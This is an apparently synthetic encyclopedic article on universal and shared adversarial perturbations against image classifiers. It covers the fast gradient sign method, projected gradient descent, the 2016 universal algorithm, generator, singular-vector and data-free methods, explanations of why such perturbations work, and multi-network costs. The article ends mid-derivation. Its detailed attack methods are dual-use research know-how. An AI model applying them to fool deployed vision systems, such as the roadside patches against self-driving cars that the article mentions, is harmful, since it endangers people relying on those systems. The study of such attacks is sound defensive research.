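# Adversarial perturbations shared across neural networks, and how much of the input they must change

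## What a shared perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a machine learning model answer wrongly. Usually, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph, and an image classifier assigns the picture to a different class even though a person sees no difference. Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first known ones to 1988 and the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks.

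Those attacks needed a new computation for each picture. A shared perturbation is one fixed change that has to work across many images, several networks or several viewpoints. An attacker can compute it once, in advance, without seeing the input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single faint pattern can change a network's answer on most photographs, so an attacker only has to add the pattern to each new photograph. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) did something similar with a sticker, which one person can compute offline and others can download and print. The attacker may also not know which network is in use. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of someone who puts a patch on roadside infrastructure without knowing which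 model the approaching car runs.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The result also depends on the network's parameters θ, which are set by training and which the attacker does not change.

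A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while the attacker changes x to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute this one with little computation.

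Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why very small changes can be enough to alter a network's output. A linear score w·x is the sum of all pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and a perturbation δ shifts it by w·δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the shift is largest when every value changes by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shift equals εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.01 the score shifts by about 15, although each pixel value changes by only one percent of its range. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score by zero on average, because its positive and negative effects cancel.

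Neural networks are only roughly linear, but the same reasoning gives a quick attack on them, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

At ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a logistic regression, a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. This ε is large, but the digits stay readable because they are almost pure black and white. For a linear model with two classes, the best δ depends on the signs of the weights and on the class, not on the particular image, so every 3 can share one perturbation and every 7 can share its negative. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so a single perturbation isn't guaranteed to work across images, and an attacker has to search for one that does.

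### Norms, the budget and projected gradient descent

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and the budget ε is the largest size that the attacker may use. Three norms cover nearly all of the literature, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) gives them in compact form:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

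The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values changed. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

A grey image of four pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), becomes (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90) when the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) is added. The perturbation changes two pixels, so its ℓ0 norm is 2. Its ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.04. If the attacker instead raises all four pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.04, but the ℓ2 norm grows to 0.08 and the ℓ0 norm to 4, so a limit on one norm does little to determine the size in another.

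Papers can be hard to compare because they count changed pixels differently and use different scales for pixel values. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once for ℓ0 if any of its three colour values has changed, whereas counting each value separately can give a number three times as high. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255, with budgets of 10 in ℓ∞ and 2,000 in ℓ2. The average image in their test set had norms of about 250 and 50,000, so both budgets were roughly 4% of the image's norm. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ℓ∞ budget is about 0.04. *LAMP* (2026), a recent universal perturbation for models that take in several images at once, has a budget of 12/255, or about 0.05. These budgets are imperfect measures of how hard a change is to see; Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly captures human judgements of similarity.

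The standard way to spend a budget is projected gradient descent. It replaces the one large step of the fast gradient sign method with many small ones:

1. Step: move δ a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Project: if δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not.
3. Repeat.

For an ℓ∞ budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a single update. In terms of δ it reads

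$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

where S is the set of allowed perturbations and Π the projection onto it. Suppose that a step has carried the perturbation of the four-pixel image to (0.03, 0, −0.07, 0). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, projection clips the third entry and returns (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). With an ℓ0 budget of one pixel it keeps the largest entry and deletes the other, which leaves (0, 0, −0.07, 0). An ℓ2 budget shrinks the whole list in proportion. In each case the attacker also keeps the perturbed pixel values between 0 and 1.

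The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so this procedure could have stopped at poor ones. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart, often at nearly right angles, but their loss values were almost the same. They therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments, and a failed attack never proves that a network is safe within the budget. Proving safety requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation can do more than a stated amount of damage.

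### What a perturbation can be shared over

Everything so far concerned one image, one network and one fixed way of presenting the image to the network. Each of these can vary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, treat several images, several networks and several transformations as instances of one problem, with a weighted sum of losses over what they call domains. If one lets all three vary together, the sum runs over triples of an image x with label y, a network f and a transformation t:

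$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \sum_{(x,f,t)} w_{x,f,t} \; L\big(f,\, A(x,\delta,t),\, y\big)$$

Here A(x, δ, t) is the picture that reaches the network after the attacker has applied δ and the transformation has acted. The weights w add up to 1. Equal weights make the attacker maximise the average loss, and unequal ones can favour the cases that are hardest to fool. The familiar attacks follow by holding some parts of the triple fixed:

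| What varies | What stays fixed | The resulting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Image, network, transformation | Perturbation of a single image |
| Images | Network, transformation | Universal perturbation |
| Networks | Image, transformation | Ensemble attack |
| Transformations | Image, network | Perturbation for several views |
| Images and positions | Network | Universal patch |

When a perturbation is shared across images, A adds it to each image, giving x + δ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require a universal perturbation to have a norm within the budget and to change the predicted label of a randomly drawn image with at least a chosen probability. Their algorithm, the first for finding such perturbations, builds up δ by going through sample images one at a time.

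In an ensemble attack, the sum runs over networks the attacker has access to. Success on a held-out network, one not used in the computation, is called transfer, and the formula does not guarantee it.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) accounts for different views by setting A to t(x + δ), where t may rotate the image, darken it or add camera noise. For solid objects, x is the surface texture and t renders the object from a random angle. The method, expectation over transformation, draws new transformations at every gradient step and averages the loss over them. It also measures the size of the perturbation after the transformation, because a change to a texture matters only as far as it shows in the rendered picture.

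Changing a perturbation's position in the image is a special kind of transformation because it moves the perturbation but not the background. Brown and colleagues define an operator that scales and rotates a patch and pastes it over the image at a random location. They optimise the patch to maximise the expected log-probability of a chosen class over images, transformations and locations. An attacker can also include several networks in this expectation. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark dataset, contains patches optimised jointly over several networks, many images and a range of shifts and rotations.

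A shared perturbation must, by definition, fool every case in a set, including the hardest, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest perturbation that fools the hardest case alone. In practice, Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

### Shape, aim and access

A dense perturbation changes every pixel, and an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget keeps it faint. A sparse perturbation changes a few scattered pixels, under an ℓ0 budget that usually lets each of them take any value. A patch changes one connected region, again with no limit on the change inside it, so *CaptionFool* (2026) describes one patch attack as a variant of a sparse attack. The natural measure of size for sparse perturbations and patches is coverage, the fraction of the image's pixels they change. That patch attack targets networks that divide an image into a grid of squares.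 Changing one square out of 196 gives a coverage of about 0.5%, but the patch's ℓ∞ norm can be close to the maximum of 1. Brown and colleagues concluded that defences against faint changes over the whole image may not protect against a large change in one small area.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the label the attacker chose. In the general formula, a targeted attacker minimises the loss for the chosen class instead of maximising the loss for the correct one. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as strictly weaker. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class, so they report results for the easiest target, the hardest, and a random one. A shared targeted perturbation has to push every case to the same class, and *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) notes that this makes the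 optimisation problem stricter for patches used across varied images.

Access to the network matters because projected gradient descent needs gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute the gradients from them. A black-box attacker has neither. NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, from full to minimal knowledge, with "gray-box" attacks in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but lacks the parameters. Some black-box attackers query the network and learn from its outputs. Others compute a perturbation on their own networks, to which they have full access, and rely on it transferring to the target without any queries.

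### Counting successes

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The attack success rate is the share of originally correctly classified inputs that the network gets wrong after the attacker adds the perturbation. Suppose a network labels 8 of 10 images correctly, and a perturbation changes the predicted label of 6 of those 8 and 1 of the other 2. The fooling rate is 7/10, or 70%, and the attack success rate is 6/8, or 75%. The fooling rate does not depend on the correct labels, so someone without labelled data can still measure it.

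The names used in papers do not reliably follow this division. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines the fooling rate by label changes, as does *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025). But *SAIPAS* (2025), on the recognition of targets in radar images, computes the fooling rate only over correctly classified inputs and equates it with the attack success rate. In *LAMP*, the attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that lead to incorrect outputs. For targeted attacks, *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) excludes images that already belong to the target class and counts how many of the rest the model assigns to that class. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare without their definitions.

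Unlike these rates, the joint success rate measures how often one perturbation succeeds on every network, image or view in a set. Wang and colleagues use it in two forms. With several networks, they count an image as a success only if all the networks misclassify it. With several images or views, they sort these into groups and count a group only if the perturbation succeeds on every member. The joint rate can never exceed the lowest individual rate, and it can be much lower. If a perturbation fools each of two networks on 75% of the images, the joint rate may be anywhere between 50% and 75%, depending on how many of those images the two networks have in common.

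## Computing one perturbation for many images

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal perturbations image by image. Later methods are faster or need fewer images, and some need none.

### The 2016 algorithm

The attacker picks a network, a budget, a target fooling rate and a set of sample images, and starts with a perturbation δ of zero. For each image x in turn, the algorithm does the following:

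1. Check: if the network already gives x + δ a different label from x, go on to the next image.
2. Extend: otherwise, find the smallest extra change r, in ℓ2 norm, that makes the network give x + δ + r a different label from x.
3. Add: replace δ with δ + r.
4. Project: bring δ back within the budget, as in projected gradient descent.

The algorithm makes several passes over the set and stops when the fooling rate on it reaches the target. Nobody can compute the smallest change in step 2 exactly for a large network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate it with DeepFool, an earlier attack on single images. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

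Suppose that each image has only two pixels and that the perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) may have an ℓ2 norm of at most 4. Image A's label changes once δ₁ reaches 3, and image B's label changes once 0.6δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ reaches 3. The algorithm first fools A with (3, 0). This yields only 1.8 for B, so the algorithm adds the missing 1.2 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and arrives at (3.72, 0.96), which has a norm of 3.84 and fools both images. If B's label instead changed once δ₂ alone reached 3, the algorithm would arrive at (3, 3), whose norm of 4.24 is too large. Projection would shrink it to (2.83, 2.83), which fools neither image, and no other perturbation within the limit would fool both. A small shared perturbation is possible in the first case because the directions that fool A and B overlap.

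Projection can undo earlier successes, so one pass is rarely enough. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the repeated passes are not guaranteed to converge. The algorithm also looks for any universal perturbation that fits the budget, rather than the smallest one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so they had about ten images per class. They then added each perturbation to 50,000 validation images that had played no part in the computation. The fooling rates on the network that each perturbation was computed for were:

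| Network | ℓ2 budget of 2,000 | ℓ∞ budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates differ by at most 2.4 percentage points from the rates on the 10,000 sample images, so the perturbations generalized beyond the sample. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, one for every two classes, still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set. The perturbations also fooled networks other than the one they were computed for, though usually at much lower rates.

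Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that most images in each class received after the perturbation. Although the attack was untargeted, for most classes this was one of the same few labels.

### Gradient steps on an averaged loss

The 2016 algorithm is slow because it runs DeepFool separately for each image that it has not yet fooled. Shafahi and colleagues replaced this with ordinary gradient steps on the average loss over the sample:

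$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big\{L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i),\, \beta\big\}$$

This is projected gradient descent with a small batch of images at each step in place of a single image.

The cap β limits each image's loss because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the network gives the correct class of one image a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that image has a loss of about 46, as much as the combined loss of twenty images on which the probability is 0.1. An attacker who maximises the plain average can therefore raise it a great deal by increasing the loss on a few images, without fooling the network on any others. With the cap, an image adds nothing more once its loss reaches β. On the Inception-V3 network, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap.

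Shafahi and colleagues ran both methods on the same 5,000 ImageNet images for ten passes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. They report accuracy on perturbed images instead of the fooling rate, because the fooling rate also rises when a perturbation corrects a mistake. Inception-V1's accuracy on validation images fell from 69.7% to 40.7% with the 2016 algorithm and to 19.8% with gradient steps. VGG-16's fell from 70.9% to 36.0% and 22.5%, respectively. The gradient method took 482 seconds on Inception-V1, compared with 9,856 for the 2016 algorithm, and 953 seconds on VGG-16, compared with 6,076. Because both methods stopped after ten passes, these results compare speed and don't show how far the 2016 algorithm would have lowered accuracy with more time.

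The attack's strength also depends on the type of gradient step. Plain gradient steps reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 42.6%, while steps using momentum, the sign of the gradient, or the Adam optimiser reduced it to between 13% and 14%. The method also needs a fair number of images; against Inception-V3, the attack became much stronger once the sample contained more images than there were classes. Because each step takes so little computation, Shafahi and colleagues could also use the method to train networks to resist universal perturbations.

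Later work changed the loss and got higher fooling rates. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) lowered the logit of the correct class relative to the highest other logit, again with a cap. With the same ℓ∞ budget of 10, they reached fooling rates of 88.9% to 96.2% on five ImageNet networks. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, a later paper by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, removed the need for correct labels by lowering the cosine similarity between the logits of x and x + δ. This gave fooling rates of 90.2% to 97.4% after about one minute on a single GPU, compared with the several hours they reported for the 2016 algorithm.

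### Generators, singular vectors and attacks without data

An attacker can also train a second network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) feed 100 random numbers into the generator and scale its output to the allowed size. They then add it to a batch of images and run them through the attacked network. The error is propagated back through that network to train the generator, so the attacker needs full access to it. Hayes and Danezis also assume access to the attacked network's training data. On ImageNet, they trained the generator for 150 passes over 40,000 images.

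With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, Hayes and Danezis's method produced error rates of 84.6% (VGG-19), 88.1% (ResNet-152) and 77.1% (Inception-V3) on perturbed validation images, compared with 82.3%, 87.9% and 73.8% for the 2016 algorithm. Hayes and Danezis write that their method consistently does better, but with an ℓ2 budget the 2016 algorithm did better on two of these three networks. The practical advantage of their method is that it can turn new random numbers into a new perturbation without further training. A generator trained on a single fixed list of random numbers did no better than one trained on changing lists.

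Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignore the labels and disturb a hidden layer instead. Let f(x) be the list of numbers that this layer outputs. Its Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each of these outputs changes with each pixel value, so for a small perturbation f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ J(x)δ. Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the δ that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of images:

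$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p = \varepsilon} \; \sum_{j} \|J(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q$$

The solution is a singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking the Jacobians of all the images. For p = q = 2, it is the ordinary leading singular vector, the direction that the matrix stretches most. The power method finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose and rescaling the result. A similar iteration works for p = ∞, which matches an ℓ∞ budget. The matrix would take up about 30 terabytes for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, but automatic differentiation can compute the products without building it. With a single image and the loss in place of the hidden layer, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

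Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 images to reach fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. With 16 images, they still reached a fooling rate of 56%. They estimate that 32 images and 30 iterations take about one minute, whereas the 2016 algorithm needed ten minutes with 128 images and reached only about 20%. The method is therefore best suited to an attacker with very few images. Its weakness is that it assumes a large disturbance in a hidden layer will also change the label. In VGG-16, the layer with the largest of the four listed singular values (6,283) gave a fooling rate of 50%, while the layer with the smallest (1,166) gave 52%. Layers close to the input generally worked better than later ones. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on the number of changed pixels to the same objective.

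Data-free methods use none of the network's training images. Fast Feature Fool, by Mopuri and colleagues, starts from random noise and adjusts it to maximize the average output of every layer. When an attacker adds the resulting perturbation to an image, the overloaded layers pass on less useful information about that image. The method needs access to the network's parameters. Its perturbations are much less effective than those computed from training images, with fooling rates of 43.6% on VGG-19 and 47.1% on VGG-16. A later method trains a network to produce substitute images and computes the perturbation on those, reaching 72.8% on VGG-19 and 71.6% on VGG-16.

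Zhang and colleagues used photographs from other collections. With images from MS-COCO, a dataset for object detection, their perturbations had an average fooling rate of 91.6% on VGG-19 and 79.9% on ResNet-152. They count this as data-free because the attacker doesn't need the original training data, although this is less strict than using no images. Plain white images and random noise gave worse results. In their later paper, the group replaced photographs with artificial jigsaw images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) addresses the same problem.

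VGG-19 appears in nearly all of these papers, always on ImageNet and with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, so it allows a rough comparison:

| Method | Images needed | Cost | Fooling rate on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 10,000 | Several hours | 77.8% |
| Averaged loss, cosine version | Training images without labels | About 1 minute | 96.4% |
| Generator | 40,000 | Training a second network | 84.6% (error rate) |
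| Singular vector | 64 | About 1 to 2 minutes | 60% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | Gradient steps on noise | 43.6% |
| Averaged loss, substitute images | Photographs from another dataset | 1,000 gradient steps | 91.6% |

The computing times are for different hardware. The time for the singular vector is based on Khrulkov and Oseledets's estimate that it grows in proportion to the number of images.

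### Decision boundaries that share directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared universal perturbations with random ones of the same length on CaffeNet. At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of the validation images, while random perturbations fooled it on 10%.

Random vectors do so badly because little of their length points toward the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the network's label changes. The shortest way from an image to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, and in a space with d dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/√d of its length in any particular direction. It therefore has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to reach the same boundary. For most ImageNet images, the required length is about 20,000, ten times the budget. If the boundaries near different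 images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as long as a random one. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 works, so the orientations must be related.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, scaled it to length 1 and placed it as a column in a matrix. Each column is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary near one image, called the normal. The singular values of the matrix show how evenly the normals are spread over different directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all normals are parallel, so only one singular value is nonzero. The singular values fall slowly for random directions but fell quickly for CaffeNet, so a subspace with few dimensions contains most of CaffeNet's normals.

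They then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, and added it to images they hadn't used to compute the matrix. It fooled nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. This is good evidence that the shared directions matter. It also explains why a few hundred images are enough to compute a universal perturbation, because the attacker only has to find a good direction within a small subspace. But 38% is far from 85%, so some directions in the subspace must be much better than others, and the singular values don't explain why.

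Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers followed this up in 2017 with a theoretical analysis. According to Shafahi and colleagues, it proves that small universal perturbations exist if the curvature of the decision boundaries meets certain conditions.

### A feature that outweighs the image

Zhang and colleagues examine how a network responds to a perturbation without an image underneath. They feed the network an image, a perturbation and their sum separately, and record all 1,000 logits each time. They then compute the Pearson correlation between the logits for the sum and those for each part. A correlation near 1 means that the part largely determines the output, and one near 0 means that it contributes little.

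They first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one example, the logits of the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of one photograph and 0.19 with those of the other, and the network gave the sum the label of the first. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation.

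When a universal perturbation was computed to make a network classify every image as a sea lion, the logits of the perturbed image followed those of the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the logits of the original image was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also affected the logits more than the image did, but by a smaller margin. When a perturbation was computed for a single image, the image had the greater effect, and the logits of the perturbation alone did not resemble those of the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that "images behave like noise to them".

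If this is right, it should make little difference which images the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Averaged over eight target classes, perturbations computed from MS-COCO and two other photograph collections did work nearly as well as those from ImageNet. But white images and random noise failed, so the background evidently has to resemble natural photographs.

The same idea helps explain dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so a perturbed image is likely to land in one. Zhang and colleagues later tested this on VGG-16 with a perturbation that sent 90.1% of the validation images to the label "brain coral". Random noise changed the labels of 42.7% of the images, but only about 50 out of 50,000 became brain coral. The dominant label also changed when they computed the perturbation from images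 of a different single class. Both results count against a strict version of the suggestion, that a region's size alone decides how many images end up there. Brain coral is the label the network gives to the perturbation itself. When they fed the perturbation to the network alone, the ranking of the logits almost exactly matched the average ranking over the perturbed images.

In the network's first few layers, the response to a perturbed image is closer to the response to the original image, but in most later layers it is closer to the response to the perturbation. Five perturbations for VGG-16 each left the labels of 1,282 to 1,438 of the 50,000 images unchanged, and any two of them had more than 1,000 of these images in common. These images tend to contain strong edges and repetitive patterns, which may be hard for a faint perturbation to outweigh.

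The geometric account and the feature account describe the same fact in a linear model, because a perturbation along the weights w crosses the boundary in the same direction for every image and adds the same amount to every image's score. They lead to different expectations in a deep network. The feature account implies that the perturbation by itself should produce the new label and may look like something recognizable, but shared boundary directions alone don't imply either.

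### Testing the two accounts

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compares targeted universal perturbations with perturbations for single images, using projected gradient descent to compute both. Most of the experiments used a ResNet-18 network with ten broad ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 budget of 6, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The universal perturbations contained recognisable pieces. One that pushed images towards "bird" had shapes like birds' heads when magnified. To test whether the network responded to these shapes, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels out of each perturbation and added each square to images on its own. The squares with the highest attack success rates also looked most like the target class. This supports the feature account, although resemblance was judged by eye.

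Universal perturbations also kept part of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them by more than eight pixels, while a perturbation for a single image dropped to the chance level of 10%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an argument in the paper's appendix shows that some tolerance to shifts follows from universality itself, whatever the perturbation contains. A universal perturbation works on both an image and a shifted copy of it. If the network largely ignores shifts, moving the image to the left has the same effect as moving the perturbation to the right.

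Another experiment, by Park and colleagues, measured how useful the features are for recognising the class. They gave each image a random target class, added a perturbation towards that class and relabelled the image to match, so that only the perturbation linked the image to its label. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal ones. Accuracy was 74.5% with perturbations made for single images and 23.2% with universal perturbations, compared with 10% for guessing. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

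So the features in a universal perturbation dominate the attacked network's output, but another network can learn little from them about what birds or cars look like. Park and colleagues used two images to test whether this is only because the images have to share the perturbation's budget. Perturbations for pairs of images led to an accuracy of 57.1%, but perturbations for single images with half the budget led to 76.6%. Sharing therefore changes what the perturbation contains as well as how strong it is per image.

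Park and colleagues' evidence on the geometric account is less direct because they did not measure decision boundaries, but it raises a problem with how that account describes universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had run their algorithm several times with the images in different orders and found that the normalised inner product between any two results was at most 0.1. The perturbations point in almost unrelated directions on this measure, and the team called them diverse. Park and colleagues found that repeated runs for one target class produced very similar patterns, and that penalising similarity mostly just moved the patterns around. Two copies of the same bird's head in different places can have an inner product near zero, so counting directions in pixel space may make universal perturbations look more varied than they are.

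Together, the boundary measurements are good evidence that many images share directions that fool the network. The feature account better describes what lies along those directions, but it is based mainly on targeted perturbations and on convolutional networks from 2021 or earlier.

### One perturbation, many chosen classes

Fort (2023) showed in *Multi-attacks* that one perturbation can send each image in a set to a class chosen for that image. By contrast, a perturbation that acts as a feature outweighing every image should push them all towards the same few labels.

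The method is projected gradient descent without the projection step. Fort picks n images and a random target class for each, then uses the Adam optimiser to adjust one shared perturbation so that the average cross-entropy towards these targets falls. The main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and small CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. After 200 steps, a single perturbation made the network classify every image as its target class in sets of up to about 160 images. In larger sets, more images in total were classified as their targets, but not all of them, probably because the optimiser concentrated on the easier images.

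Fort did not limit the size of these perturbations, and describes their ℓ∞ norms as still "pretty large" compared with the usual limit of 8/255. The perturbations are computed for a fixed set of images, whereas a universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen. At this resolution, a perturbation has about 940 adjustable values for each of the 160 images.

Higher resolution made the attack easier. Fort resized the images to various resolutions, added a perturbation of the same resolution and enlarged the result for the network. At higher resolutions, one perturbation could control more images. Its ℓ∞ norm was also smaller, while its ℓ2 norm stayed about the same. Judging from the plot, Fort suggests that the number of images grows with the logarithm of the resolution, whereas the number of pixels grows with the square of the resolution.

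To explain these results, Fort imagines each image surrounded by N regions, in each of which the network confidently assigns some class. A perturbation moves every image into one of its surrounding regions. If all C classes are equally likely, the chance that one image lands in its target class is 1/C, and the chance that all n do so is (1/C)ⁿ. For at least one suitable perturbation to exist among N possibilities, N(1/C)ⁿ has to be at least 1, which gives

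$$n_{\max} \approx \frac{\log N}{\log C}$$

With n = 160 and C = 1,000, N is about 10⁴⁸⁰. Fort says only that the exponent is in the hundreds, and concludes that no defence could cover all of these regions one by one.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions that the classes are equally likely and that the class one image reaches is independent of the class another reaches. Universal perturbations violate both assumptions, since a single one can send 90% of all images to brain coral. The formula also assumes that the optimiser finds a suitable perturbation whenever one exists. Fort inferred N from the number of images the attack could handle instead of counting the regions, so the experiment cannot confirm the formula.

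In other experiments, Fort replaced the photographs with random noise, which made no visible difference. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on correct labels. Fort also optimised a single perturbation, P, to have different effects at different strengths. Adding P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P to one picture of an aeroplane made the network assign it to five different chosen classes. Another perturbation kept a picture of a bird in one chosen class at every whole multiple up to 60. The effect lasted up to about 160, although Fort had optimised only for multiples up to 60.

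One perturbation can control fewer images when it has to fool several networks together. Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, then attacked the average of their logits for 500 steps on sets of 128 images. Fewer images reached their target class as the average included more networks.

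## Optimising one perturbation against several known networks

As in Fort's experiment, even an attacker with full access to every network usually needs a larger perturbation to fool more of them at once. For linear classifiers, the minimum size of that perturbation can be calculated exactly from the distances to the decision boundaries and the angles between them.

### The price of sharing

Take an image that two linear classifiers both label correctly, and suppose that both decision boundaries lie at the same distance m from it. This distance is the margin. Let u₁ and u₂ be the unit normals, the vectors of length 1 that point from the image straight towards each boundary, and let θ be the angle between them. A perturbation δ moves the image a distance u₁·δ towards the first boundary and u₂·δ towards the second, so it reaches both if

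$$u_1\cdot\delta \ge m \quad\text{and}\quad u_2\cdot\delta \ge m$$

Adding the two conditions gives (u₁ + u₂)·δ ≥ 2m. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and u₁ + u₂ has length √(2 + 2cos θ), which equals 2cos(θ/2). Therefore

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{2m}{\|u_1+u_2\|_2} \;=\; \frac{m}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

A perturbation of this length, pointing halfway between u₁ and u₂, reaches both boundaries, so this length is the minimum. If the normals point the same way, adding the second classifier doesn't increase the required norm. If they are 90° apart, the attacker needs a norm of 1.41m, and at 120° a norm of 2m. At 180° no perturbation works, because moving towards one boundary means moving away from the other.

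The formula also applies to several images and one network. In the earlier example with two-pixel images, the directions for images A and B were 53° apart, and each image needed a push of 3. The smallest shared perturbation is (3, 1.5), with a norm of 3.35, while the 2016 algorithm found one with a norm of 3.84.

For K classifiers whose normals are all perpendicular to each other, the same argument gives √K·m, so four classifiers cost 2m and a hundred cost 10m. The price grows much more slowly if the normals have something in common. If every pair has the same positive cosine c, the smallest norm is

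$$m\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,c}}$$

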